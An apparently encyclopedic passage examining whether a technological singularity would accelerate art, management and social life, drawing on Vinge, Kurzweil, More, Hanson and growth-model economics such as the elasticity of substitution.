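# Whether a technological singularity would extend to art, management and social life

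## What the singularity hypothesis claims and how far it might reach

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology advances so fast that it breaks with all earlier history and quickly transforms human life. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that such a period will come, either because a greater-than-human intelligence does the inventing or because each round of growth speeds up the next. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is often a point at which a quantity goes to infinity, but most people who apply it to technology do not mean that anything becomes infinite.

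For decades the singularity was a subject for mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers. In 2026 the heads of AI companies began to speak of it in the present tense. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026). *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects similar statements from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind ("in the foothills") and the founders of the payments company Stripe, who called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked" in their letter.

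The hypothesis is vague partly because it is unclear how far the acceleration would reach. The signs these people cite come mostly from software, mathematics and the founding of new companies. A choir, a hospital ward or a town council may still be working at the same pace as before. People who agree about the machines can still disagree about whether the acceleration would extend to groups like these.

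### Four definitions

The oldest version comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, through his friend Stanislaw Ulam, and does not involve a thinking machine. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and "changes in the mode of human life", which together seemed to approach a singularity beyond which human affairs could not continue as people know them.

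In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The definition mentions only machines, but "all the intellectual activities" must include composing a symphony and running a company. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good had already expected machines to make "useful political and economic suggestions".

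In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge defined the singularity as the point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said it would be caused by the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He expected it to loom over "human affairs" well before it came, and to trouble people in creative work. He insisted that superhuman intelligence was essential to the singularity, and that without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Some later sceptics expect an outcome much like this.

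The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, defined the singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it ruptures human history. He argued that it would follow from accelerating returns, the thesis that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies better tools for the next. His version of the hypothesis is the most sweeping. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that the singularity would transform "every institution and aspect of human life", including business models.

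Von Neumann, Vinge and Kurzweil all bring in human affairs when they explain the term, as Good did in his earlier essay. But technology can transform an activity without accelerating it. If a town's only theatre closes because everyone stays at home with a headset, technology has transformed theatre there, but nobody in the town writes plays any faster. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg found nine meanings of the term in the literature. In describing the one he labels accelerating change, he puts economic growth and social change in brackets, as things "linked" to technological growth, and the disagreement is about that link.

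### The narrow claim and the wide claim

The narrow claim is that technology accelerates while art, management and institutions keep changing at roughly their own pace. The wide claim is that art, management and other human activities accelerate too.

Few people hold either claim in a pure form. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) comes close to the narrow claim when it predicts an immense rate of new discoveries and adds that people in the 2030s will still "express their creativity, play games, and swim in lakes". But it also predicts that many more people will make art. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, a lecture by Jack Clark (2026), a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, defines the singularity by the pace of science and technology and adds that its implications "reach across every aspect of life". Someone who holds the narrow claim could accept even this wide-sounding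 statement, since the singularity could have implications for an activity without changing its speed.

The wide claim has two parts, and people can easily argue for one and think they have shown both. The first part, spread, is that technology speeds up an activity, as when a composer orchestrates in an afternoon what used to take a month. The second, feedback, is that gains in that activity speed up technology in turn. For example, a laboratory with better managers runs fewer duplicate experiments and makes decisions in a day that used to take a month, so the next tool arrives sooner.

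The idea of feedback in management is old. Sandberg quotes the economist Alfred Marshall, who held that more labour and capital generally lead to better organisation, which makes both more efficient. Good thought that his machines would have an advantage here too, because they could link up and act as one, while human committees must use "the slow medium of speech". It is harder to see how feedback would work in art. Vinge hints at one way when he lists artistic advantage among the reasons why nobody could stop automation. Artists who want better tools help to pay for them, though this feedback is weaker than that in a well-run laboratory.

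A film studio could cut its production time by nine tenths without making any computer chip better. The acceleration would then have spread to film without feeding back into computing. Conversely, where research depends on managers, funders and regulators who do not speed up, they become a bottleneck that limits the whole process, however fast the other steps become.

### What "acceleration" means outside technology

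Computing has a natural measure of progress. Kurzweil plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 machines from across the twentieth century. By his estimate, that number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The curve may not continue, but its meaning is clear because buyers in both 1910 and 2001 wanted more calculation for less money.

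Nobody has a unit like that for painting or for running a hospital. One alternative is to count turning points, as Kurzweil does for technology, where he claims that the rate of "paradigm shifts" doubles every decade. Sandberg objects that recent events have left more records and look more dramatic from close by, and that it is easy to pick, knowingly or not, the points that fit. One formula in his survey uses five data points and converges on 2053. A list of art movements or management fashions would have the same faults, and probably worse ones, since people agree even less on what counts as a new one.

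The standards for judging progress can also change. Just before the remark about a singularity, Ulam records that von Neumann knew the standards of value in mathematics were partly aesthetic, and worried that people might come to care less about abstract science. "The interests of humanity may change," he said. If audiences in 2050 value something that today's critics ignore, those critics cannot judge whether artistic progress has accelerated.

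What researchers can do is measure several things and keep them apart. Four measures recur in the evidence.

The easiest measure is the volume of output, such as the number of songs, papers, companies or lines of code. Clark uses it when he reports that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. It is also the measure least closely related to progress, because the extra code may add features or may only make the same features take more lines.

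Cost and time per work counts the hours and money that go into one finished piece, whether a film or a hiring decision. Good foresaw a case in which this measure would improve and little else would. If machine intelligence hit a ceiling, he wrote, machines would still produce music and poetry at great speed, most of it "uninspired by gifted human standards". (He thought it odds-on that there was no ceiling.)

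The third measure is how fast styles or practices change, such as how long one musical style stays dominant or how long firms take to reorganise around a new tool. This measure can mislead, because fashions can change quickly without progressing and surface changes may not reflect deeper ones. Kahn cites an analysis of US census data in which the number of one-person firms rose 20% from 2025 while the formation of larger companies stayed roughly flat. That is a change in who starts firms, but it may not be a change in how people run them.

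The last measure is how readers, juries, employees or later generations rate originality or quality. This is closest to what most people mean by progress in art, but it is slow and noisy, and it can grow far more slowly than the volume of work. Sandberg describes Rescher's law, under which the number of first-rate findings in science grows only with the logarithm of total investment. Each tenfold increase in investment adds the same number of first-rate findings as the one before it, while second-rate findings may grow in proportion to investment. If art followed the same pattern, a vast rise in output would bring only a modest number of extra masterpieces.

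A hypothetical country shows how much the measures can differ. Its 1,000 novelists each write one novel a year. Its readers spend 60 million hours a year on new novels and take six hours to read each one, which makes ten million readings, or 10,000 for the average novel. Suppose a machine then lets each novelist finish a hundred novels a year, while the readers' total hours stay the same. Volume rises a hundredfold, and the time to write a novel falls from a year to under four days. But there are still only ten million readings, so the average novel is read 100 times.

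The effect on style depends on the readers. Suppose a new style catches on only after a million readings, because other novelists ignore it until then. At most ten new styles can catch on in a year, with or without the machine. The machine changes nothing if the country was already near that limit, but styles may start to turn over faster if a lack of new ideas had kept it far below.

The quality of the prizewinning novels depends on how novels are selected for the critics. The country's critics together read 500 novels a year and give prizes to the best 20. They used to read half of all novels and now read one in 200. If a filter finds the very best novels for them, the winners can come from the top 0.02% of all novels, compared with the top 2% at best before, and should be better. If the critics pick their 500 at random, the winners will be about as good as before. If each novelist's hundred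 books are near copies of one another, 99 of them add little, however good the filter is. Answers to whether literature has accelerated can therefore range from "a hundredfold" to "not at all".

Mathematics had a case of this in October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 open problems. Kahn reports that mathematicians think people will need months, perhaps years, to work through the proofs and understand them. Mathematics at least has verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose results people can check easily and reliably. Software can confirm a formal proof before anyone has understood it, but there is no comparable way to check a novel.

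### Exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity

Arguments about the singularity often confuse two kinds of growth. In exponential growth, a quantity doubles in a fixed time. It gets very large but is finite at every date. In the other kind, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the doubling times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. If the doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, infinitely many of them fit into 20 years.

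| Year | Exponential: every doubling takes 10 years | Finite-time: every doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 20 | 4 | infinite |

The right-hand column is an example of hyperbolic growth. Sandberg gives the general equation as X′ = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows and g is a positive constant. The exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps produce more. When φ is 1, growth is exponential. When φ is above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date, and when it is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes an intermediate case, doubly exponential growth, which outpaces any exponential but never reaches infinity. Kurzweil forecasts this type of growth and says explicitly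 that the growth rates stay finite.

Feedback enters the mathematics through the exponents. In one model that Sandberg reviews, past inventions and accumulated capital both help to produce new inventions. Neither is strong enough alone to cause explosive growth, but together they can cause it if their exponents add up to more than one. Someone who thinks a singularity would extend beyond technology could hope that better management would contribute in a similar way.

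No real quantity becomes infinite, so a model stops applying where it predicts an infinity. World population is the standard example. It followed a hyperbolic curve from the year 1 to 1958, according to *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024). Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, extrapolated such growth to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years, and noted that the population's growth rate had already peaked in 1970. One explanation in Sandberg's survey is that people shifted from having many children to investing more in each, which would mean that a change in family life ended the hyperbolic growth.

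Neither hyperbolic nor exponential growth has a visible starting point. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) argues that no particular date separates the slow part of hyperbolic growth from the fast part. Altman describes exponential growth as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. A growth curve therefore cannot settle whether Stripe's founders were right when they told their investors that the singularity began in January 2026.

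### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Argument can show that a position is consistent, or that it rests on a premise its holders have not noticed, such as the assumption that transforming an activity also accelerates it, but it cannot establish how large an effect would be. Once someone has supplied the numbers, growth models can estimate how much a slow activity would hold back a fast one. The estimate is only as good as the guess about how easily one activity can replace the other.

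The historical record covers long enough periods to show how earlier technologies affected the pace at which artistic styles and firms changed. Its weakness is that tools like the printing press and the telegraph did not write books or manage people themselves. Someone who believes a singularity would extend to art, management and social life can always reply that this time the tool does the work itself.

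Experiments provide the strongest evidence of cause and effect. Researchers give AI to randomly chosen writers or managers and compare their results with those of others who work without it. This works well for measuring cost, time and judged quality, but reveals little about styles or institutions, which change over years and across whole populations. Observing AI in actual use can capture changes at those larger scales, especially in volume, but doesn't show how much of a change is due to AI.

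Forecasts show what informed people expect and which steps they think will be slow. Their dates deserve some suspicion. In 1962, Good guessed that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive in 1978. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open.

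## The first debate: Vinge, Hanson, More and Kurzweil, 1993 to 2002

Between 1993 and 2002 a small group of writers debated how fast the rest of the world would change if technology began to advance much more rapidly. Most of them expected machines to become more intelligent than people eventually, and they disagreed mainly about how quickly companies, customers and governments would adapt. No machine of the time could write a decent novel or run a department, so they argued from analogies, equations and a few examples from business.

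### Vinge on artists and committees

Vinge mentioned art only in passing in 1993, and his remarks point in two directions. In one passage, he argued that nobody could stop automation, partly because it gives artists an advantage and a ban would only leave each advance to someone else. This explains why artists would adopt new tools, but it doesn't imply that art would speed up. If every film studio buys the same software, each may need it just to keep its share of the audience.

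In another passage, Vinge describes technology making art harder. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what future technology could do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They used to be able to set what they couldn't imagine millions of years ahead. Now their most careful extrapolations led to it soon, and even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to posthuman characters. Vinge expected people in other creative fields to face the same problem. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. He was forecasting that art would be different, and perhaps more difficult, but not that it would be faster. Comic-book artists who can no longer impress readers with explosions may take as long as ever to find a new technique.

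Vinge also suggested a way for art and management to feed back into technology. He thought that people might reach superhuman intelligence by amplifying their own minds with computers, and that this could be easier than building an AI. Besides direct links between brains and computers, he proposed "human/computer symbiosis in art", which would combine a machine's ability to generate images with a person's aesthetic judgement. He also proposed a network that would make a team more effective than its members, with new rules of order to keep meetings on their subject and separate people's expertise from their egos. The network is the more plausible source of feedback, because teams design computers. Art would contribute only if what people learned from making images with a machine also helped them design machines.

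Vinge remarked that a world without superhuman minds would never properly absorb its technical riches. In that world, hardware stops improving because nobody has managed to automate its design, and people enjoy a golden age that is also an end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted. Vinge therefore agreed with his later critics that people can absorb only so much technology, but he expected superhuman minds to do the absorbing. Whether that would change the pace of an orchestra or a school depends on whether those minds had any part in running it.

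### Kurzweil's law outside computing

Kurzweil argued for the wide claim more directly. He stated the law of accelerating returns for any evolutionary process and said that the singularity would "transform all spheres of human life". The law applies only if each stage supplies tools for the next and the results can fit some purpose better or worse. That purpose is survival in biological evolution and might be speed for a given price in computing, but it is hard to say what it would be in painting.

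Kurzweil's second argument for extending the singularity to art concerned the machines themselves. He counted musical and artistic aptitude as part of human-level intelligence, and he thought that a machine at that level would necessarily go far beyond it, partly because machines can copy what they learn. A computer can pass a skill to billions of others at once, whereas a person who has learned French can't download it to a friend. If one machine learned to compose well, there could soon be any number of good composers. This argument assumes that machines will reach human level in art, but it doesn't require art to be an evolutionary process. It concerns the supply of composers more than how quickly audiences take up new music.

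Education is one social activity for which Kurzweil gave long-run figures. He wrote that investment per school student had grown tenfold in constant dollars over 120 years, and he took this as a sign of exponential growth in education and learning. But that is one doubling every 36 years, while he estimated that computing power for a given price was doubling every year. The figure also measures spending, which can rise tenfold without schools teaching ten times as much.

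### From exponential growth to infinity

Kurzweil put his argument into a small model. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. With a and b as constants, the model has two assumptions:

V = aW

dW/dt = bV

The first equation makes computing power proportional to knowledge. The second makes knowledge grow at a rate proportional to computing power, because better computers help people design the next ones. Substituting the first into the second gives dW/dt = abW, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself. The solution is the exponential W = W₀e^(abt), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start, and its doubling time is about 0.69/(ab). If ab is 0.1 per year, knowledge and computing power both double about every seven years.

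Kurzweil then added N, the amount of money spent on computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially too. Now dW/dt = bNV, so the growth rate of knowledge itself keeps rising, and the result is a double exponential. (The formula that Kurzweil printed as the solution simplifies to a constant raised to a multiple of t², which grows more slowly than that. Solving his equations directly does give the double exponential he describes.)

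The roboticist Hans Moravec thought the first assumption was too cautious, because the effects of independent innovations multiply. If a new circuit, a new chip layout and a new algorithm each double a computer's speed, together they make it eight times as fast. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) therefore replaced V = aW with V = e^W. As long as people make discoveries at a steady pace, W = t and V = e^t, which is the ordinary exponential of Moore's law. But if computers make the discoveries, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = e^W. Starting from W = 0, this gives V = 1/(1 − t). Computing power is 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and becomes infinite at t = 1.

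The two men later agreed that this went too far. Moravec pointed out that new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and that searching a larger stock of knowledge may take more computation. They also agreed that Kurzweil's version was too pessimistic. So they looked for the weakest assumption that would still produce an infinity, and found that a very weak one was enough.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, covers the general case, which in Kurzweil's notation is dW/dt = W^p with W = 1 at the start. This is the equation for growing knowledge from Sandberg's survey, with the constant set to 1. Dividing both sides by W^p and integrating gives

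(1 − W^(1−p)) / (p − 1) = t

If p is greater than 1, W^(1−p) shrinks towards zero as W grows, so W becomes infinite at t = 1/(p − 1). This is t = 1 when p is 2, t = 10 when p is 1.1, and t = 100 when p is 1.01. The unit of time is how long knowledge would take to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, if p were exactly 1.

| p | W at t = 5 | W at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 148 | 22,026 |
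| 1.1 | 1,024 | infinite |

Small frictions could therefore matter a great deal if they affect the exponent. Hanson (1999), in *Re: Hans Moravec*, quotes a message in which the computer scientist Hal Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating ever more computers and people would create "friction". If such friction lowered p from 1.1 to 0.9, the model would yield a thousandfold gain by t = 10 instead of a singularity.

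No term in these equations stands for society. The effects of a slow regulator, or of a company that doesn't know what to do with its new computers, appear at most in the constants a and b. Those constants affect how fast knowledge grows but not the kind of growth. For example, halving b doubles the doubling time, but the growth is still exponential.

Spending, N, comes closest to a social term, since people decide how much to spend, but Kurzweil had it grow at a steady rate. In another version he let the resources for computing grow in step with knowledge, so that total computing power rises as W², and this version does reach infinity. Whether growth is exponential or leads to a singularity then depends partly on whether investors and governments keep raising their spending as knowledge grows, an institutional question that Kurzweil settled by assumption.

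### The 1998 symposium

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to each of them, and a two-week discussion followed on the email list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Good and Stent were invited but did not comment.

In a short comment, the physicist and science-fiction author Gregory Benford, whom Vinge names in his reply, supplied a term missing from the equations. Benford held that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular and that there always is one. He meant that nothing works perfectly, that power and support fail, and that outraged outsiders get in the way.

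Benford is right about the mathematics if the resistance grows fast enough. When p is 2, knowledge becomes infinite at t = 1. Subtracting a drag proportional to W, as in dW/dt = W² − W/2, only delays this singularity, in this case to about t = 1.39. A drag that eventually outgrows the feedback prevents it. Subtracting W³/1,000, for example, makes knowledge level off at 1,000. Benford didn't say which kind of resistance he expected. Red tape that takes the same share of every project's time would be too weak to prevent the singularity, but coordination problems that multiply with every new system might be strong enough.

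Benford also thought that anyone who raced ahead would still depend on everyone else for physical power. Vinge disagreed with him only on this point, replying that superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure and would not especially need "the stay-behinds". The idea that those who advance quickly can bypass everyone else came up again four years later.

Max More, a philosopher who advised businesses on how to handle change, developed the social objection furthest. He doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to superintelligence, since people already have human-level intelligence and have not yet worked out how to raise it. He doubted even more that a superintelligence would transform the world within weeks. To change anything outside its own thoughts, it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. It would speed these up a little but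 would mostly have to work at their pace. Instead of a singularity, he expected a "Surge" of fast but continuous change, at a pace set by economies, organisations and people.

More's argument is strongest when there are only a few superintelligences. A lone machine might solve a design problem in a second and then wait a month for a supplier to sign a contract. If there were millions of superintelligences, many of the suppliers could be superintelligences too. More acknowledged that the speed of change would depend on how many there were and how far they outperformed people. He still expected institutions to slow them down, but he gave no reason why those institutions would have to remain human.

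Hanson's objections were about economic growth. He argued that if minds or machines calculate faster, some kinds of production become cheaper and world output jumps once, but it doesn't necessarily grow faster afterwards. For example, suppose an economy with an output of 100 grows by 2% a year, and new computers make it 10% more productive overnight. Output jumps to 110 and then goes on growing by 2% a year. After 35 years it is 220 instead of 200, so the gain is still 10%.

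A defender of the intelligence explosion could reply that such jumps would come in a series, each making the next one easier. Hanson answered that people make the easiest improvements first. Computers had helped engineers for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because design tasks got harder as engineers got better tools. This disagreement is about the exponent p, which falls if harder tasks cancel out part of the gain from better tools. The model's behaviour depends on whether p stays above 1.

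In the least dramatic comment, the physicist Michael Nielsen saw no reason why very intelligent machines would take over every activity in which people care about being dominant. He pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that people and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on what one means by dominance. Similarly, machines might occupy a niche that people hardly use, a possibility Nielsen called "Limited AI". Parts of human life would then go on much as before. This is close to the narrow claim, but Nielsen's reason was that the machines would operate elsewhere, not that a bottleneck would slow them down. Vinge found the comparison with bacteria apt and added that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star.

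Vinge's answer to More on speed was thin. He repeated his essay's analogy that people can try out possibilities in their heads several orders of magnitude faster than natural selection can try out designs in the real world, and that machines would be faster still. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, took this to mean that progress speeds up with processor speed, and raised two problems. Progress had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and computers had become far faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress.

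The second problem is less serious than it looks, because the computers of that century did not choose their own research questions. But the analogy covers only the time needed to find an idea, whereas More was writing about the time needed to carry one out, and neither man mentioned this gap. An architect can sketch fifty houses in a month, but builders will still need most of a year for each one.

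Vinge did address that time in a reply to Sandberg. Advanced regions used to be at a disadvantage, he said, because they were reluctant to scrap infrastructure they had already paid for. He expected new technology to become so much better and so easy to install that people would have to adopt it, however much they had invested in the old. He thought this could leave something like a third world spread through every country, "perhaps even city block by city block". On this view, even Vinge's version of the singularity would not reach everyone at once.

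Vinge attached a 1996 essay that goes further, at least for management. Companies compete, merge and break up, and when one fails, its knowledge can survive in others. Vinge suggested that superhuman minds might live like this, joining into one large mind to solve a hard problem and then splitting into smaller minds. The slow organisations More described would then no longer be an obstacle, because reorganising a company would be the same activity as thinking. Vinge offered this as one of several scenarios that contradicted each other.

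In another scenario, which Vinge called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the technology is the bottleneck. The best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, much as first-rate findings increase only with the logarithm of investment under Rescher's law. This would happen because large systems become too complex to coordinate. Vinge did not claim that this was true, but he thought it the most likely barrier to progress.

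### Stones in a stream

More and Kurzweil took up the question directly in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), an exchange on Kurzweil's website. They agreed on almost everything except the mechanism. More was now willing to call the Surge one kind of singularity, and Kurzweil said his laws implied at least a Surge. Kurzweil put the singularity at about 2045. More's best guess was around the middle of the century, with a range from 2020 to 2100.

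More accepted that a double exponential might describe the development of new technologies, but not "their full implementation and effects". He mentioned that electricity and the telephone had taken decades to spread, but most of his case came from his own work. Companies kept buying powerful software for managing customer relationships, and the projects kept failing. The software worked, but the companies had planned badly and had not changed their procedures or their employees' incentives to fit the software. More concluded that different parts of technology and human life would advance at different rates, "with the slower holding back the faster".

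Kurzweil agreed with the first half of that sentence and rejected the second. He wrote that some people still plough with oxen, and that this has not appreciably slowed Intel's chip design. He compared cultural and religious resistance to stones in a stream, which the water flows around.

The example of the oxen is true but irrelevant, because Intel doesn't need ox-drawn ploughs to make microprocessors. More's claim matters for things that the fast activity depends on. A chipmaker needs electricity, building permits, trained engineers and customers who can use a faster chip, and a long enough delay in any of these will slow it down.

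The example also creates a problem for Kurzweil. The farmers with the oxen lived through the same decades as Intel, and the doubling of computing power did not double the pace of their farms. If technology can advance quickly without them, they can stay slow. The better Kurzweil's argument defends fast technological progress, the less it supports his view that every sphere of life will be transformed. To hold both positions, he has to show that the fast parts of society don't depend on the slow parts but will change them anyway.

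Kurzweil's example of an obstacle that research can bypass was the controversy over stem cells. Opponents wanted to ban therapeutic cloning, in which researchers create a cloned embryo to obtain its cells. Kurzweil said the dispute had spurred work on turning one type of cell directly into another, which he considered a better method anyway because cloning requires egg cells, which are scarce. This is a real case of a bypass, but it worked because the opponents objected to one method and researchers knew of another. Switching methods would not avoid a rule that every new treatment must pass a trial in patients. Kurzweil also did not estimate how much time researchers lost or gained by changing methods.

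Kurzweil replied to More's example of failing software projects that organisations unable to master change "will not be the ones to thrive". Competition does work this way in some industries, but it takes time. If slow firms lose a tenth of their remaining customers each year, they still serve about half of them after six or seven years, by which time computing power that doubles yearly has grown about a hundredfold. Customers also need somewhere else to go. A bank that can't use new software may lose its customers to another bank, but people can't switch to a faster court or parliament. Kurzweil's reply therefore applies to a good part of management and much less of political life.

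Kurzweil's best evidence came from long trends. Two world wars, the Great Depression and the Cold War had barely slowed the growth of computing and the economy. This is evidence against the idea that a shock or a cultural rebellion would derail technology, though More himself had called that unlikely. It is weaker evidence about everyday delays. Kurzweil's curves already include the delays caused by slow committees in the twentieth century, so they can't show how much faster computing would have grown without them. They also can't show whether committees would matter more if computing grew a thousand times faster.

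Kurzweil conceded that some parts of technology improved more slowly than others. He estimated that the productivity of software developers doubled about every six years, while the power of processors for their price doubled every year. At those rates, processors would improve 64-fold in the time it took programmers to become twice as productive. He regarded both trends as exponential and saw no problem. More would ask whether better processors are of much use without better programs.

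### Necessary inputs and bypasses

Much of the dispute between More and Kurzweil comes down to whether the fast activities depend on a slow one or whether people can find a way around it. Both cases exist, and each man had a good example. More's companies could not benefit from their software until their employees changed how they worked, while Kurzweil's biologists could do without the embryos.

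Sometimes the answer depends on what people will accept. Suppose a machine writes an opera in a day, but singers need six weeks to rehearse it. If audiences insist on live singers, a new opera will take at least six weeks to stage however fast the machine becomes, but if they are happy with synthetic voices, no rehearsal is needed. Similarly, a company's staff may take a year to learn new jobs, but customers don't have to wait for them if a rival with almost no staff can serve them just as well. But a town that wants a decision from its voters can't replace them with something faster, because that would produce a different kind of decision.

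Many activities are not inputs to technology. A choir that sings for its own pleasure does not slow down chip design, and faster chips may not change how it rehearses. Neither More's argument nor Kurzweil's applies much to the choir, since More discusses what slows technology and the progress Kurzweil describes can continue without affecting how the choir sings.

More was less sceptical than this suggests. He expected people eventually to understand thought, emotion and social processes well enough to remove the brakes. Because he thought this would happen only close to the singularity, he suspected that Kurzweil's curves overstated early progress and might understate progress in the last stages, when practice would catch up with technology. The Surge is therefore closer to a delayed version of the wide claim than to the narrow claim.

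In *Singularity and Surge Scenarios*, More (2009) again distinguished a Singularity from a Surge. He listed sunk costs, activist opposition and regulation among the factors that would favour a Surge, using American nuclear power as his example. He returned to the subject in 2025 with an essay, "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*.

Argument alone can't establish how many of the slow activities are necessary, how easily something faster could replace them (economists call this the elasticity of substitution) or how long the detours take. More admitted that he couldn't model his brakes. He wrote that they might delay the transition by only a couple of years, or perhaps by 20. If computing power doubles every year, it grows fourfold during the shorter delay and about a millionfold during the longer one.

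## Growth models: when slow activities hold back fast ones

More could not model his brakes, but economists had been studying a related problem since the 1960s. William Baumol and William Bowen, studying the finances of the performing arts, pointed out that a string quartet still takes four players as many minutes to perform as when it was composed. Most other workers produce more in an hour than their predecessors did. Musicians' wages have to rise roughly in step with everyone else's, or fewer people would become musicians, so a live quartet gets more expensive relative to a shirt or a clock.

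If productivity elsewhere rises by 3% a year and the quartet's does not rise, the quartet's relative cost doubles in about 23 years and quadruples in 47. Economists call this the cost disease. But a listener whose wage also rises by 3% a year can still buy a ticket with the same number of hours' work, and can buy everything else with fewer hours than before.

Whether slow activities limit the whole economy depends on how easily people can use more of the fast ones in their place. The cost disease alone doesn't imply such a limit, since a country can have both very expensive string quartets and very fast computers.

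### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one thing can replace another. If one becomes 10% cheaper relative to the other, people use about 5% more of it relative to the other when the elasticity is 0.5, and about 20% more when it is 2.

Take a hospital that combines diagnosis, X, with nursing, Z, and suppose that the two count equally. With σ as the elasticity, the standard formula for the hospital's output Y is

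Y = (½X^ρ + ½Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Both inputs start at 1, so output is 1. Machines then raise diagnosis to 100 while nursing stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and Y = 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or about 1.98. No amount of diagnosis could raise output above 2, because patients still need nurses. When σ is exactly 1, output is the square root of XZ, or 10. When σ is 2, output is 30.25, because better diagnosis can make up for most of the missing nursing.

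| Elasticity | Output when X = 100 | Output when X = 10,000 | Diagnosis as a share of spending when X = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 30.25 | 2,550 | 91% |

Output in the top row is capped only while nursing stays at 1. If robots raise nursing to 10, output rises from 1.98 to about 18. If nursing also reaches 100, output is 100 at every elasticity.

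More's phrase "the slower holding back the faster" describes the top row. Kurzweil's bypasses amount to a higher elasticity. That does not support the wide claim, because a hospital that manages with fewer nurses has not made nursing any faster.

The last column of the table is useful because statisticians record spending, whereas nobody can observe an elasticity directly. When a fast activity becomes plentiful, its share of spending shrinks if the elasticity is below one and grows if it is above one.

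### Hanson's machine workers

In 1998, Hanson argued against Vinge that faster calculation would probably raise output only once. That same year, his *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998) modelled a case in which growth itself would speed up. In this model, which he announced on the Extropians' email list, machines can replace workers as well as help them.

The full paper, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from an ordinary growth equation in which labour has a weight of 0.25, ordinary capital 0.5 and computers 0.02. Population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology improves by 1%. The price of computers halves every two years, which is a continuous fall of about 34.7% a year. The economy's steady growth rate is then

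(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

The division accounts for reinvestment, since part of any extra output goes into machines that produce still more. Once machines can do any job, investors can buy labour at the price of computers. Labour's weight moves over to the computers, and the sum becomes

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

In Hanson's model, the economy now doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. He considered these assumptions conservative, mainly because faster economic growth does not speed up technological progress in the model. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, machines need to take over only one of labour's 25 percentage points for growth to accelerate continually instead of staying steady.

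Hanson also allowed for people keeping some jobs, for instance because customers enjoy the status of being served by a person. If those jobs keep a weight of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months. They slow growth only slightly, but Hanson's equation has an elasticity of substitution of one between human and other inputs. The human jobs therefore keep the same share of income however scarce they become relative to machine work, and no ceiling can arise.

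*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) describes a different human constraint on growth. People would rather consume now than later, and this impatience limits the supply of investment and keeps the world in a slow mode of growth. Based on historical trends, Hanson thought the economy might switch to a fast mode, limited only by the world's wealth, in about a century and a half.

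### Automation without acceleration

Two centuries of automation have not raised economic growth much. The American economy grew at a fairly stable rate for most of the twentieth century while tractors, assembly lines and computers took over one job after another. That does not fit an older model by the economist Joseph Zeira, also with an elasticity of one, in which each further step of automation makes the economy grow faster.

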